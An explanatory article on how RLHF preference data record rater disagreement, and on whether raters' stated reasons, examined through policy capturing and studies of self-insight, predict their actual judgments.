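# Using Raters' Stated Reasons to Explain and Repair Disagreement in Preference Data

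## What are preference data, and what is a rater's stated reason?

Preference data record which of several AI responses a person preferred, or how the person scored each one. Developers use them to train language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). A rater is anyone who judges the responses. Paid professionals do most of the rating for the best-known models, but ordinary users also do some, and AI models now do part of it.

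Raters often disagree about the same responses. Their choices alone do not explain why, so some research teams also ask raters what they value in a response, or why they chose the one they did. If the answers are accurate, they could show whether a disagreement comes from a mistake to correct or a difference of view to respect in training.

### From a judgment to a reward

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes the method in three steps. Developers first train a language model to follow requests. They then collect preference data and use them to train a reward model, a second model that takes a prompt and a response and returns a single number. Finally, they adjust the language model so that its responses get higher numbers from the reward model.

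Suppose a user asks whether it is safe to eat rice left on the kitchen counter overnight. Response A, which is 250 words long, explains how bacteria multiply in cooked rice, covers storage times and temperatures, and advises the user to throw the rice away if in any doubt. Response B says, "No, throw it away. Reheating will not make it safe." Two raters, Mara and Tom, compare the responses. Mara chooses the long, cautious Response A, and Tom chooses the short, direct Response B.

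The interface determines what Mara and Tom can enter. In *HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024), Wang, Bukharin and colleagues gave raters three degrees of preference in each direction, from slightly better to much better, plus an option for cases where neither response was valid. They left out a tie so that raters would look harder for small differences. In *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025), Zhang, Milli and colleagues had each rater pick one response out of four. In *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (2024), Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues showed raters up to four responses to an opening prompt. Raters placed each response on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect", and the software stored its position as a number from 1 to 100. Developers often reduce even graded answers to a pair, with one response "chosen" and the other "rejected". As Lambert points out, "chosen" means better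 than the alternatives on the screen. Both responses may be right, as they are here, or both may be wrong.

Suppose a third rater joins Mara and Tom and slightly prefers B. *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (Lv, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) collected at least three expert votes on each pair of research reports and kept only the majority's choice. Under that rule, B wins and Mara's vote is lost. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) used a scale from −3 to 3 and dropped any item whose three closest judgments spanned more than two points. With Mara at −2, Tom at 2 and the third rater at 1, this pair would be dropped. When only one person rates each prompt, as in PRISM, the data cannot show the disagreement.

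### What a 60/40 split records

Most reward models turn choices into numbers with the Bradley–Terry model, a formula for paired comparisons. It gives each response a score r and sets the probability of a preference at

P(A preferred to B) = 1/(1 + exp(r_B − r_A))

The probability that a rater chooses A depends only on the gap between the two scores. It is 50% when the scores are equal, 73% when A leads by one point, and 95% when A leads by three. Training adjusts the scores to make the recorded choices as probable as possible, by minimising the average of −log P over those choices.

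Suppose a large group of raters judges the two answers about rice, and 60% side with Mara and 40% with Tom. If p is the probability that the reward model assigns to a choice of A, the average loss is −0.6 log p − 0.4 log(1 − p). This is smallest at p = 0.6, which requires r_A − r_B = log(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. The disagreement is then represented only by the long answer's slightly higher score.

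The lead has no fixed meaning. The score represents whatever aspects of a response the raters happened to use, as *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) explains. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists among the formula's assumptions that a single score settles each preference and that it makes no difference who the rater is. If the second assumption fails, very different groups of people can produce the same 60%:

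| What the raters are like | Share choosing A | Two different raters disagree | One rater, asked twice, disagrees with themselves |
|---|---|---|---|
| All alike; each picks A six times in ten | 60% | 48% | 48% |
| 60% always pick A, 40% always pick B | 60% | 48% | 0% |
| 20% always pick A; 80% see no difference and toss a coin | 60% | 48% | 40% |

Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026) prove the general point in *What Does Disagreement Mean?* If we code a choice of A as +1 and a choice of B as −1, a 60/40 split fixes the average at 0.2 but nothing else. The share α of answers that would have been a tie or a refusal, had the interface allowed one, can lie anywhere from 0 to 0.8. The persistent disagreement τ, which is the variance between raters' own average answers, can lie anywhere from 0 to 0.96 − α. Recruiting more raters does not narrow these ranges, because every combination inside them predicts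 the same 60/40 split. The proof assumes that people without a preference choose A or B with equal probability. If they favor one option, the choices reveal even less.

The last column of the table suggests a partial remedy. Saravanan and colleagues show that disagreement between raters and disagreement within one rater differ by exactly half of τ. Asking the same raters a second time would therefore separate the stable split in the second row from the noise in the first, and a "no preference" button would reveal the third group. These steps would show that Mara and Tom's split is stable, but not what they disagree about.

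Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, use "hidden context" to mean anything that affects a rater's judgment but is not given to the reward model. This includes the rater's identity and the criterion the rater applied. Asking raters about their criteria is an attempt to record some of this context.

### Four ways of stating criteria

Raters mostly state their criteria as attributes, which are qualities that a person perceives or names, such as helpfulness or safety. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) builds on the distinction between attributes and cues, which are observable features such as the number of words. For example, a reader has to infer informativeness from cues such as length, wording and layout. Research teams have asked raters for their criteria in four forms, at different moments.

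A stated priority is how important a rater says an attribute is in general, apart from any particular choice. Kirk and colleagues collected stated priorities in a survey before the raters had any conversations. Raters used a slider to mark how far they agreed with statements such as "It is important that an AI language model produces factual and informative responses". Other items covered fluency, safety, creativity, helpfulness, the range of viewpoints and the rater's own values. Mara might put safety near the top, while Tom might put helpfulness there. Stated priorities appeal to people who want to personalise AI systems because a rater has to answer only once, and the answers could in principle be used to predict judgments of responses not yet written. But the survey doesn't record what Tom would accept as helpful in an answer about rice.

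The second form is a set of attribute ratings for one particular choice. After each conversation, the PRISM raters returned to the response they had scored highest in the opening round and rated the importance of possible reasons for choosing it, such as "I chose this response because it was well-written", from very unimportant to very important. Mara would rate how important safety was in her choice of A over B. The attributes match those in the survey, so a researcher can compare the two. However, raters gave these ratings after at least one more turn with the model that wrote the winning response, and that later exchange could affect how they explained the earlier choice.

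Raters can also explain a choice in free text. In the HelpSteer3 work, Wang and colleagues asked for one or two sentences with every judgment. Zhang and colleagues have explanations for 44% of their comparisons, written turn by turn, whereas raters in PRISM answered an open question about the whole conversation at the end. Tom might write that A buries the answer under storage advice. In a comment like this, a rater can give a reason that isn't on any prepared list, such as a factual error, and can point to the exact passage. But comments are incomplete. If Tom does not mention safety, that may mean that safety didn't matter to him, that both answers seemed safe enough, or that he had run out of patience. A stated reason is what a rater gives as the basis for one particular judgment, whether as free text or as attribute ratings.

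The fourth form is the criterion score, a rater's score for a response on one named attribute, given alongside the overall judgment. In HelpSteer2, Wang and colleagues had raters score each response on five-point scales for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity before choosing between the two. Such a score describes the response as the rater sees it but does not show whether the attribute mattered to the choice. It could reveal that Mara and Tom see the same response differently. PRISM contains similar scores, but only for the response the rater liked best, so they can't be compared with scores for the rejected responses.

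### What could lie behind the disagreement

At least five causes would leave the same entry in the data, with Mara for A and Tom for B:

- A slip. Tom skims A, misses its advice to throw the rice away, and would change his choice if someone pointed this out.
- An unclear prompt. The user never says whether a yes or no is enough. Mara assumes that the user wants the reasons, and Tom assumes that the user is standing in the kitchen with the pan.
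- A different perception of the responses. Mara takes the length of A as a sign of care. To Tom the same 250 words look evasive.
- Different weights. Both find A more thorough and B easier to act on, but thoroughness counts for more with Mara.
- Inconsistency, the part of a rater's judgments that would change if the same item came round again. Tom has no settled view and might well pick A tomorrow.

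Inconsistency resembles a slip, but a rater who slips would recognise the right answer, while an inconsistent rater may have no settled preference. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) draws on a long line of survey research to argue that people sometimes answer without holding any opinion, and sometimes form a preference on the spot from whatever is in front of them.

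The right response to a disagreement depends on its cause. *Data Annotation as Measurement* (2026) recommends retraining raters, giving them feedback or removing them if they failed to follow the instructions, and improving the instructions if those left the answer open. The word "helpful" is a typical problem. Ghafouri and colleagues note that one rater may take it to mean informative, another emotionally supportive and a third practical. If Mara and Tom disagree only because they read the word differently, the remedy is to clarify the question. If they hold different values, it may make sense to train for each of them separately. HelpSteer3 removes contested pairs whatever the cause. Wang and colleagues justify this by saying that either the task was too subjective or the raters had missed something important.

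Perception and weights are the hardest to separate because both can be stable and neither involves an error. For example, suppose each rater scores the answers from 1 to 5 for thoroughness and for ease of use, and the overall judgment is a weighted average of the two scores.

In one version, Mara and Tom both give A 5 for thoroughness and 2 for ease of use, and both give B 2 and 5. Mara puts 70% of the weight on thoroughness, so A wins by 4.1 to 2.9. Tom puts 30% on it, so B wins by the same margin. In another version, both raters weight the attributes equally but score the answers differently. Mara gives A 5 for thoroughness and 3 for ease of use, and gives B 2 and 5, so A wins by 4 to 3.5. Tom, who finds A padded, gives it 3 and 2 and gives B 3 and 5, so B wins by 4 to 2.5. The choices are the same in both versions, so the Bradley–Terry formula would treat them alike. *Reward Modeling from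 Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) describes this gap in the training signal, where the label records the preference but not which dimensions decided it or how important each one was.

Stated criteria can distinguish the two versions, at least in theory. In the first version, the criterion scores agree but the stated priorities differ, while in the second, the priorities agree but the scores differ. A comment from Tom might show which version applies faster than either the scores or the priorities would.

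All of this depends on whether the raters' statements are any good. The rest of the evidence has to address whether the criteria raters state predict their judgments, and whether we can use those criteria to tell if a disagreement comes from a slip, an unclear prompt, a difference in perception, a difference in weights, or mere inconsistency.

Answering yes to the first question would not settle the second. Tom may dislike A at first sight and then give it low scores on every criterion, including safety, which psychologists call the halo effect. His criterion scores would then predict his choice almost perfectly, but only because they repeat it. Conversely, his stated priorities might predict nothing, yet a single remark that he had overlooked the last paragraph of A would be enough to identify a slip.

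## How can one find out what drives a rater's judgments?

To test what raters say about their criteria, researchers need an estimate of those criteria that comes from the judgments alone. Psychologists developed a method for this in the 1950s and 1960s while studying how clinicians and other professionals make decisions. They took many judgments by the same person and calculated how much each feature of a case shifted that person's judgment.

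### The lens model

The method grew out of a theory of perception. People often have to judge something they cannot observe, such as a patient's intelligence or tomorrow's weather, so they infer it from cues they can observe, each of which is an imperfect guide. In diagrams of the theory, lines spread from the hidden quantity to the cues and meet again at the judgment, like rays passing through a lens. *Brunswik's Lens Model* (Kaufmann, Adelman and colleagues, 2025) traces the idea to Fritz Heider. Egon Brunswik made it quantitative, and Kenneth Hammond applied it to clinical judgment in 1955.

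Hammond had ten clinical psychologists estimate the IQ of 78 patients from four scores on the Rorschach inkblot test. He could measure how well each score predicted a patient's result on a standard IQ test, which is one side of the lens, and how strongly each score was related to a clinician's estimates, which is the other. The median correlation between the estimates and the test results was 0.47.

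With AI responses, the first side of the lens is often missing. A food scientist can check whether advice about leftover rice is correct, but no test can settle whether Response A is better than Response B for everyone. A researcher who only wants to know what influences Mara and Tom can still use the other side, which connects the cues to their judgments.

A cue's influence on Mara's judgments depends on both how she perceives a response and how much weight she gives to what she perceives. Replacing the cues with her criterion scores would isolate the weights, unless her overall impression of a response affects those scores (a halo effect).

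### Policy capturing, step by step

Psychologists call the method policy capturing, or judgment analysis. Suppose a researcher wants to know how Mara judges answers to questions about food safety. The first step is to choose the cues, often after asking people who do the task what they look at. This researcher chooses accuracy, measured by the number of correct claims out of ten, length, measured by the number of words, and caution, measured by the number of warnings.

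The researcher then prepares about 90 responses in which the three cues vary independently, so that long responses are no more accurate or cautious than short ones. Mara scores each response from 0 to 100, and the researcher fits this equation to her scores:

Y = Σ b_k X_k + e

Here Y is Mara's score and X_k is the value of cue k, both measured from their averages so that the equation needs no constant. The weight b_k is how many points the score changes when cue k rises by one unit and the other cues stay the same. The error e is the part of the score that the cues don't explain. Linear regression finds the weights that minimize the sum of the squared errors. The researcher fits a separate regression for each rater, because an average of Mara and Tom might describe neither of them.

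Suppose Mara has also said how she divides 100 points of importance among the three attributes. Her results might look like this:

| | Accuracy | Length | Caution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw weight | 2.5 points per correct claim | 0.22 points per word | 4 points per warning |
| Standard deviation of the cue | 2 claims | 50 words | 1 warning |
| Raw weight × standard deviation | 5 points | 11 points | 4 points |
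| Captured weight, as a share of the total | 25% | 55% | 20% |
| Stated weight | 60% | 10% | 30% |

The researcher cannot rank the raw weights because they are in different units, such as points per word and points per warning. Multiplying each weight by its cue's standard deviation, a measure of how widely the cue varies, puts them all in points, which the researcher can then convert to percentages.

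The last step is to use the equation to predict Mara's scores for responses that were not used to fit it. Beckstead (2007), in *A note on determining the number of cues used in judgment analysis*, calls this the true test of competing models. An equation with enough cues can fit almost any set of past judgments, including their chance variation.

Karelaia and Hogarth (2007), in *Determinants of linear judgment*, combined results from 259 judgment tasks in 78 papers. On average, the correlation between people's judgments and the linear equations fitted to them was 0.80, which corresponds to 64% of the variance. Doherty, Stewart and Holzworth (2021) describe the variance an equation explains as a measure of consistent cue use and the remainder as inconsistency. However, the remainder also includes any stable habit the equation leaves out, so a researcher needs repeat judgments to measure inconsistency.

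The method needs only a small change to handle most preference data, which contain choices instead of scores. The researcher replaces each cue with the difference between its values in the two responses, and uses logistic regression, which predicts a probability, instead of linear regression. This is the Bradley–Terry formula with the gap r_A − r_B written out as Σ b_k(X_Ak − X_Bk). The reward model's unexplained lead of 0.41 for the long answer about rice would become a sum of contributions from named cues.

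### Measuring self-insight

Mara's stated weights for accuracy, length and caution are 60, 10 and 30, while the weights captured from her judgments are 25, 55 and 20. A common index of self-insight is the correlation between the two sets. Each set averages 33.3, so the deviations from the average are 26.7, −23.3 and −3.3 for the stated weights and −8.3, 21.7 and −13.3 for the captured weights. Multiplying the matching deviations and adding the products gives −683. Dividing this by the square root of the product of the two sums of squared deviations, about 953, gives a correlation of −0.72.

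A correlation of 1 means that the two sets have the same pattern, and 0 means they have no linear relationship. Mara's correlation is negative because length, the attribute she ranks last, has the most influence on her scores. A researcher who predicted her choices from her stated weights would often pick the wrong response.

The correlation is unreliable with only three attributes. Two unrelated sets of normally distributed weights would produce one at least as far from zero as Mara's about half the time. Even with 100 choices per person between options with nine attributes, Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025), in *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, describe each person's correlation as noisy and rely instead on the distribution across hundreds of people. The correlation also ignores the size of the differences. Someone who states weights of 40, 30 and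 30 but uses 80, 10 and 10 gets a perfect 1. Morris and colleagues therefore add the average absolute gap between stated and fitted weights, which would be 30 percentage points for Mara.

Another problem is that captured weights depend on which responses the researcher uses. Suppose the standard deviation of length in the test responses had been 10 words instead of 50. Mara would still add 0.22 points per word, but length would account for only 2.2 points in the third row of the table. Her captured weights would be about 45, 20 and 36, and her correlation would rise from −0.72 to 0.96, even though neither her judgment nor her self-description had changed. The researcher therefore has to specify the range of responses when asking her how important length is, because the answer can differ between a set that runs from 20 words to 400 and one that runs from 90 to 110.

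### What can distort the weights

Raw weights avoid some of this instability. *Measuring the importance of cues in policy capturing* (1982) estimated the weights of 14 people under three patterns of correlation among the cues. The raw weights did not change significantly across the patterns, but the standardised weights and the simple correlations between cues and judgments did. Fourteen people are too few to rule out small changes in the raw weights, but the contrast is a good reason to report raw weights alongside the percentages.

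Correlation between cues also makes their weights less certain. Longer AI responses, for example, tend to contain more claims and warnings. If the other cues predict 75% of the variation in length, the standard error of the length weight doubles, and the researcher needs about four times as many judgments to restore the original precision. If two cues always rise and fall together, the researcher can't estimate their separate weights from any number of judgments.

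Researchers can construct responses in which the cues are independent, as Mara's researcher did, but some combinations are hard to believe, such as a 40-word answer with ten correct claims and four warnings. Raters may treat these differently from ordinary responses. Brunswik wanted researchers to sample cases from the environment in which people make their judgments. Kaufmann and colleagues note that many later studies cite him but don't sample this way.

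With too few judgments, a cue can influence a rater without reaching statistical significance, and researchers have often counted such cues as unused. Beckstead reports a recommended minimum of 50 judgments per person for four to ten uncorrelated cues, and another recommendation of 80 or 90. Most people can make 40 to 75 such judgments in an hour.

Beckstead's clearest example is a 1978 study by Phelps and Shanteau, in which seven livestock judges rated breeding pigs from written descriptions with 11 independent cues, and then from photographs. The judges seemed to use 10.1 cues on average with the descriptions and only 0.9 with the photographs. But each judge had made 128 judgments from descriptions and only 16 from photographs, which covered eight pigs. In nearly half of the comparisons, a cue was more strongly related to the judge's ratings with photographs than with descriptions. Small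 samples can also inflate such estimates, so we can't tell from the photograph ratings how many cues the judges used. Treating undetected cues as unused would also make a rater look less self-aware, since every cue that the rater mentioned and the test missed would count as a false report.

In *Assessing Metacognitive Knowledge in Subjective Decisions*, Cash and Oppenheimer (2024) argue that sessions of more than 100 artificial cases tire people and push them towards simpler strategies than they would normally use. They asked participants to choose among three hypothetical homes only 14 times, with six attributes per home, and then to divide 100% among the attributes according to how much each had affected their choices. A hierarchical model estimated everyone's weights together, using data from the whole group to supplement each person's 14 choices. This makes individual estimates possible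 with few data, but it also pulls unusual people's estimates towards the group average, so it may understate how much raters differ.

Finally, the researcher may have left out a cue. If Mara dislikes a lecturing tone and the longer responses happen to sound friendlier, the effect of tone will appear in the equation as an effect of length. Karelaia and Hogarth looked for signs of missing information by correlating the part of people's judgments that the cues did not explain with the unexplained part of the true outcomes. The correlation averaged 0.03 when experimenters supplied the cues and 0.13 when people had to find the cues themselves, as raters of AI responses always do. Judges in the second group were probably using information that the researchers had not measured, although non-linear use of the listed cues could also contribute. Researchers can reduce the problem by adding controls,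 as Chen and colleagues do for the model that wrote a response and the response's position.

### Rules that are not weighted sums

The equation assumes that a strength in one cue can make up for a weakness in another, and that each additional unit of a cue has the same effect. People often don't judge this way. Tom might reject anything over 200 words, or look only at whether the first sentence answers the question. He might also require a response to be both correct and safe before he considers anything else.

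Morris and colleagues tested for such rules by fitting several models to each person's choices. One was the ordinary weighted sum, and the others used combinations of three simplifying rules, such as relying on a single attribute. The weighted sum fitted best for only 40% of participants. Kitch and Shah (2026), in *Learning What Evaluators Value*, cite an interview study by Keswani and colleagues in which 10 of 20 people deciding who should receive a kidney used thresholds or other non-linear rules.

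Linear equations can still predict such people's judgments fairly well. Doherty and colleagues point to hundreds of studies in which the equations were useful even though they may not have matched the mental process. But an equation can predict judgments well even if its weights don't reflect what matters to the rater, and Kitch and Shah prove that the weights can rank the criteria in the wrong order.

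A rater might give 100 points to a response that is both accurate and cautious, 10 points to one that is accurate but not cautious, and nothing to any other response. Accuracy matters more to this rater, since it earns points by itself and caution does not. If 80% of the responses are accurate, 20% are cautious, and the two qualities are independent, linear regression gives accuracy a weight of 28 points and caution a weight of 72. Adding caution usually raises the score by 90 points because most responses are accurate, while adding accuracy usually raises it by only 10 because few are cautious. If 20% of the responses were accurate and 80% cautious, the same rater would get weights of 82 for accuracy and 18 for caution.

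Two raters with the same rules could therefore appear to have opposite priorities because they saw different responses. Kitch and Shah raise this possibility for a 2023 study of expert evaluators, in which Lane and colleagues compared the weights that two groups gave to novelty and feasibility. They show that this error can't be ruled out from the reported weights, but not that it occurred.

Adding a few extra terms to the equation does not always solve the problem. Kitch and Shah prove that even models with transformed criteria and interactions between them can miss some rules by a wide margin. Their alternative assumes only that a higher score on any criterion never lowers the overall judgment. The algorithm looks for a function f that satisfies this condition, along with a linear function g, and minimises

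average of (f(x) − y)² + λ × average of (f(x) − g(x))²

The first part penalises f for predicting the overall judgments y poorly from the criterion scores x. The second penalises any departure from a weighted sum of those scores. When λ is zero, f can curve freely to fit the data, and when λ is infinite, f is an ordinary linear model. The algorithm tries a range of values for λ on three quarters of the data, keeps the one that best predicts the remaining quarter, and then refits on all of the data.

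Kitch and Shah prove that the new algorithm loses little accuracy if the rater does use a weighted sum. In their simulations with two criteria, linear regression and the new algorithm had similar errors in that case. When the lowest weighted criterion score determined the overall judgment, linear regression had about 1.2 times the error of the new algorithm after 50 judgments and more than 13 times after 1,000. On large sets of Tripadvisor hotel reviews with six criteria, the algorithm cut the avoidable part of the error by as much as 69%, although this gain was modest compared with the noise in the reviews.

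The method suits criterion scores better than cues. Few raters would mark a response down for being more accurate, but many want an answer that is neither too short nor too long, and that preference violates the algorithm's only assumption. Cash and Oppenheimer's approach can handle such preferences because it estimates a separate value for each level of an attribute. The method also needs a lot of data. Leaving aside logarithmic terms, halving Kitch and Shah's bound on the error takes four times as many judgments with two criteria and 64 times as many with six. A large group of raters may be able to supply that many judgments, but Mara alone hardly could.

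### Finding cues in large preference datasets

Developers have large collections of preference data, so researchers can now measure cues in existing responses instead of writing new ones. Software counts words or bullet points, and language models score qualities that are harder to count.

In *Rethinking Human Preference Evaluation of LLM Rationales*, Li, Ganti and colleagues (2025) applied this approach to rationales, the written explanations that accompany an AI system's answers. They started from 12 attributes, including correctness, completeness, conciseness and plausibility (defined as sounding right regardless of truth). Three language models scored the rationales on every attribute, and the study's three lead authors scored a random sample by hand. The preferences came from 1,367 mathematical and logical questions in Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare chatbots, and 80 questions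 in MT-Bench, a test of multi-turn conversation.

To allow for thresholds and interactions, Li and colleagues predicted the preferences with a large set of decision trees. They then used SHAP, which divides each prediction among the attributes according to how much each contributed. Correctness, plausibility and completeness were among the strongest predictors overall.

The estimated influence of some attributes depended on who had scored them. On MT-Bench, conciseness counted against a rationale when GPT-4o did the scoring and in its favour when Gemini did, even though both analyses used the same human preferences. With the lead authors' scores, consistency with the question had a negative influence. This seems more likely to reflect an unstable estimate from 80 questions and 12 overlapping attributes than a real preference for explanations that contradict the question. The analysis also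 pools all the raters, so it cannot show how their criteria differ.

A fixed list can also miss something important. In *What's in My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026) let software find the cues. Their method converts each response into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its content, and subtracts one response's embedding from the other's. A sparse autoencoder, a small neural network, then re-expresses the difference using 32 features, of which about four are active for a typical pair. A language model reads five pairs in which a feature is strongly active and describes what separates the responses, for example "uses emojis". Another model applies the description to 300 other pairs, and the researchers drop any feature whose values do not match the results. Finally, a logistic regression estimates how each remaining feature affects a response's chance of winning,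 with the difference in word count held constant.

Movva and colleagues ran the method on seven datasets. On a scale where 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect prediction, the features scored 0.672 on average, compared with 0.766 for a reward model trained on the same choices. A few readable cues account for much of what a reward model can predict, but far from all of it. The researchers removed questions with objectively correct answers, such as mathematics and coding, partly because embeddings are unlikely to capture whether a response is correct. The method is therefore of little use for studying accuracy, which many raters name as a priority.

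The results also depend on which responses the raters saw, because no analysis can recover how much weight a rater gives to a quality that never varied among them. PRISM drew its responses from 21 different models, and they differed mainly in style, tone and willingness to answer. Zhang and colleagues instead prompted one model to express diverse values, and its responses differed more in content, such as whether travel advice mentioned sustainability.

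The effects of some cues differed between datasets. Movva and colleagues found that an informal tone helped a response on Chatbot Arena but hurt it in PRISM. *Feedback Forensics* (2025), a toolkit for measuring the personality traits that preference data encourage, found that politeness had a strength of 0.15 in PRISM and close to zero in arena data. Verbosity had a positive strength in both. The raters, prompts and available responses differ between these datasets, so we cannot attribute the contrasts to the raters' values alone.

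A captured weight can easily mislead. In Zhang and colleagues' data, emphasising sustainability reduced a response's predicted chance of winning by 34 percentage points. Three quarters of the raters described themselves as politically centre or left, so hostility to environmental concerns is an unlikely explanation. Movva and colleagues read the examples and found that sustainability was mostly irrelevant to what the user had asked, so the raters may have been penalising a digression. Movva and colleagues therefore describe their features as correlates of the choices and do not claim that the features caused them. A classic policy-capturing experiment has an advantage here because the researcher can change one cue and keep the rest of the response the same.

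The large datasets can still reveal differences between individuals if they record who made each choice. Movva and colleagues estimated a separate weight for each rater in Zhang and colleagues' data, treating the weights as draws from a normal distribution. Raters differed most on layout, where the weights had a standard deviation of 0.42, compared with 0.22 for the next most divisive feature. Bulleted lists were far more popular overall, but an estimated 18% of raters preferred paragraphs.

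Movva and colleagues also compared their features with explanations that some of these raters wrote. Across 5,000 comparisons, a language model judged that 60.4% of the explanations matched at least one feature active for that pair. It also judged that 33.3% matched randomly chosen inactive features, so the standard for a match was loose. Even a genuine match shows only that the rater mentioned a real difference between the two responses, which may not have decided the choice.

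## Do people know the weights they use?

Mara ranked length last among her criteria, yet it influenced her scores the most. Psychologists have spent decades testing whether real people make errors like this. Most early studies found that people had, at best, modest knowledge of their own weights. Newer experiments, with better models of how people choose, have found more self-insight, although the choices were simpler than comparing two AI responses.

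### Explanations that a stranger could have given

Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, made the best-known case against trusting people's explanations of their own judgments. They argued that people explain a judgment by working out what would plausibly cause a judgment of that kind, using theories shared within their culture, rather than by observing what caused it. The explanation is correct when the plausible cause happens to be the real one.

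In one of their demonstrations, 52 passers-by compared four pairs of nylon stockings and said which was the best quality. The pairs were identical, but people chose the rightmost pair almost four times as often as the leftmost. Nobody gave position as a reason, and when the interviewers asked about it directly, almost everyone denied that it had affected their choice.

People also reported being influenced by things that had no effect on them. Nisbett and Wilson gave 152 students a passage from John Updike's novel *Rabbit, Run* in which a drunk mother accidentally lets her baby drown. Some students read a version without the description of the baby's messy crib. The passage had the same emotional impact on both groups, but 86% of the students who read the description said it had increased the impact. Students who had not read it predicted that it would increase the impact.

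In another experiment, students watched an interview with a teacher who had a European accent and who was friendly in one version and cold in the other. Most of those who saw the friendly version found his appearance, mannerisms and accent attractive, while most of those who saw the cold version found them irritating, an example of the halo effect. The students denied that their liking for the teacher had affected these ratings. Those who saw the cold version instead believed that these traits had made them like him less. Raters of AI responses could make the same mistake, citing low criterion scores as the reason for a dislike that came first.

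Nisbett and Nancy Bellows tested whether people know more about their own judgments than strangers do. They asked women to read a job applicant's file and varied five details, such as whether the applicant was attractive, had an excellent academic record or had spilled coffee during the interview. The women rated the applicant's likability, sympathy, intelligence and flexibility, then said how much each detail had affected each rating. Other participants, who had not seen a file, predicted the effects from a one-line description of each detail.

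For intelligence, the readers' reports correlated at 0.94 with the actual effects, and the strangers' predictions correlated at 0.98. For the other three ratings, the readers' correlations were −0.31, 0.14 and 0.11, and the strangers' were similar. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that an accurate report shows self-insight only if it is more accurate than a stranger's guess.

This experiment provides weaker evidence than it appears to. Each correlation compares only five pairs of averages, one for each detail. The usual 95% confidence interval for a correlation of −0.31 from five points runs from about −0.94 to 0.79. The averages could also hide what individuals knew. Suppose the spilled coffee made half of the readers like the applicant more and the other half like her less, and each reader knew how it had affected her own opinion. The average effect and the average report would both be close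 to zero, so the analysis would miss the readers' knowledge. Because each woman judged only one applicant, nobody could calculate her personal weights.

Nisbett and Wilson acknowledged other limits. They had chosen situations where they expected people to be wrong, although their own predictions of what would influence people were no better than the participants' reports. Some shoppers might have denied the effect of position to avoid looking foolish. Nisbett and Wilson also accepted that people might do better if told in advance to watch how they were deciding.

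In *How something can be said about Telling More Than We Can Know* (2006), Johansson, Hall and colleagues describe the article as perhaps the most cited in recent consciousness studies. Their own work on choice blindness, in which people explain choices they did not make, pursues the same question. A philosophical reply, *Telling Just What We Know* (2025), objects that the stockings experiment tested whether people know the causes of their decision process, while introspection is about the process itself. A shopper may have known that she was comparing the knit of the stockings. This may defend introspection well, but it does not help people who work with preference data. If length influences Mara's choices, a reward model trained on them can learn to favour length, however well she describes the experience of deciding.

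### What doctors say and what they prescribe

Policy capturing is a fairer test because it estimates separate weights for each person. Harries (1995) reviewed earlier studies in *Judgement Analysis of Patient Management*, a doctoral thesis on general practitioners. The typical result, which Slovic and Lichtenstein had already described in 1971, is that people overestimate the importance of minor cues and underestimate the importance of a few major ones. The captured weights are usually high for only one or two cues, while the stated weights are more even and almost never zero.

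People claim to use more cues than regression detects. In a 1970 study by Summers, Taliaferro and Fletcher, 131 students judged nations from four cues. Although 98% said they had used all four, regression detected use of all four in only 26%.

Part of this gap may come from weak cues that the analysis missed. But each student judged 175 cases. If the cues were uncorrelated and together explained a little over half of the variation in a student's judgments, a regression would detect a cue that explained 2% of the variation about four times in five. For a student with two cues that weak and two strong ones, it would detect all four about 64% of the time. If 98% of the students had used the cues to at least this extent, the analysis should have detected all four cues for more than 60% of students, not 26%. Many of the students must have given at least one cue almost no weight.

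The average correlation between stated and captured weights varied widely in the studies that Harries reviewed, from 0.20 for students judging job offers to 0.80 or more in other groups. Even when the correlation is moderate, stated weights may still be poor predictors of judgments. In a 1986 study by Kirwan and colleagues, 89 doctors assessed patients with rheumatoid arthritis from ten cues. The doctors' stated weights explained an average of 39% of the variation in their judgments, compared with 73% for the captured weights. Giving all ten cues the same weight explained 41%, about as much as the stated weights did. This result was unusually poor for stated weights, which did better than equal weights in most of the other studies that compared the two.

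The way people are asked for their weights seems to make only a modest difference. Cook and Stewart (1975) tried seven methods, including dividing 100 points among the cues, rating each cue and comparing cues in pairs. When people judged applications for financial aid from three cues, the stated weights explained 72% to 76% of the variation, depending on the method, and the captured weights explained 79% to 83%. For graduate school applications with seven cues, the ranges were 49% to 58% and 67% to 76%. The gap was wider with seven cues for every method, but the two tasks also differed in other ways.

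In her own research, Harries asked British GPs how likely they would be to prescribe a drug to each of many hypothetical patients. Each patient's description contained thirteen cues, which in the task on cholesterol-lowering drugs included cholesterol level and occupation. The GPs then rated how much each cue had influenced their decisions.

| Drug | Number of GPs | Average correlation between stated and captured weights | Variation explained by stated weights | Variation explained by captured weights |
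|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cholesterol-lowering drugs | 33 | 0.66 | 21% | 42% |
| Drugs to prevent migraine | 34 | 0.69 | 36% | 64% |
| Hormone replacement therapy | 12 | 0.67 | 27% | 47% |

The last column favors the captured weights, because regression fitted them to the GPs' judgments. But Harries cites several studies in which captured weights also predicted new judgments better than stated weights did.

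Cues that a GP rated low rarely had much effect on that GP's decisions, but cues rated high sometimes had a strong effect and sometimes almost none. A low rating was therefore more informative than a high one. The GPs also tended to overrate the same cues, as we would expect if they shared a theory of what ought to matter.

The GPs' descriptions of their policies were more alike than the policies inferred from their decisions. This may be a bigger problem for explaining disagreement than the errors themselves. If raters of AI responses behave like these GPs, comparing their stated priorities will make them look more similar than they are. Mara and Tom may both say that accuracy comes first and still choose different responses because of something neither mentioned.

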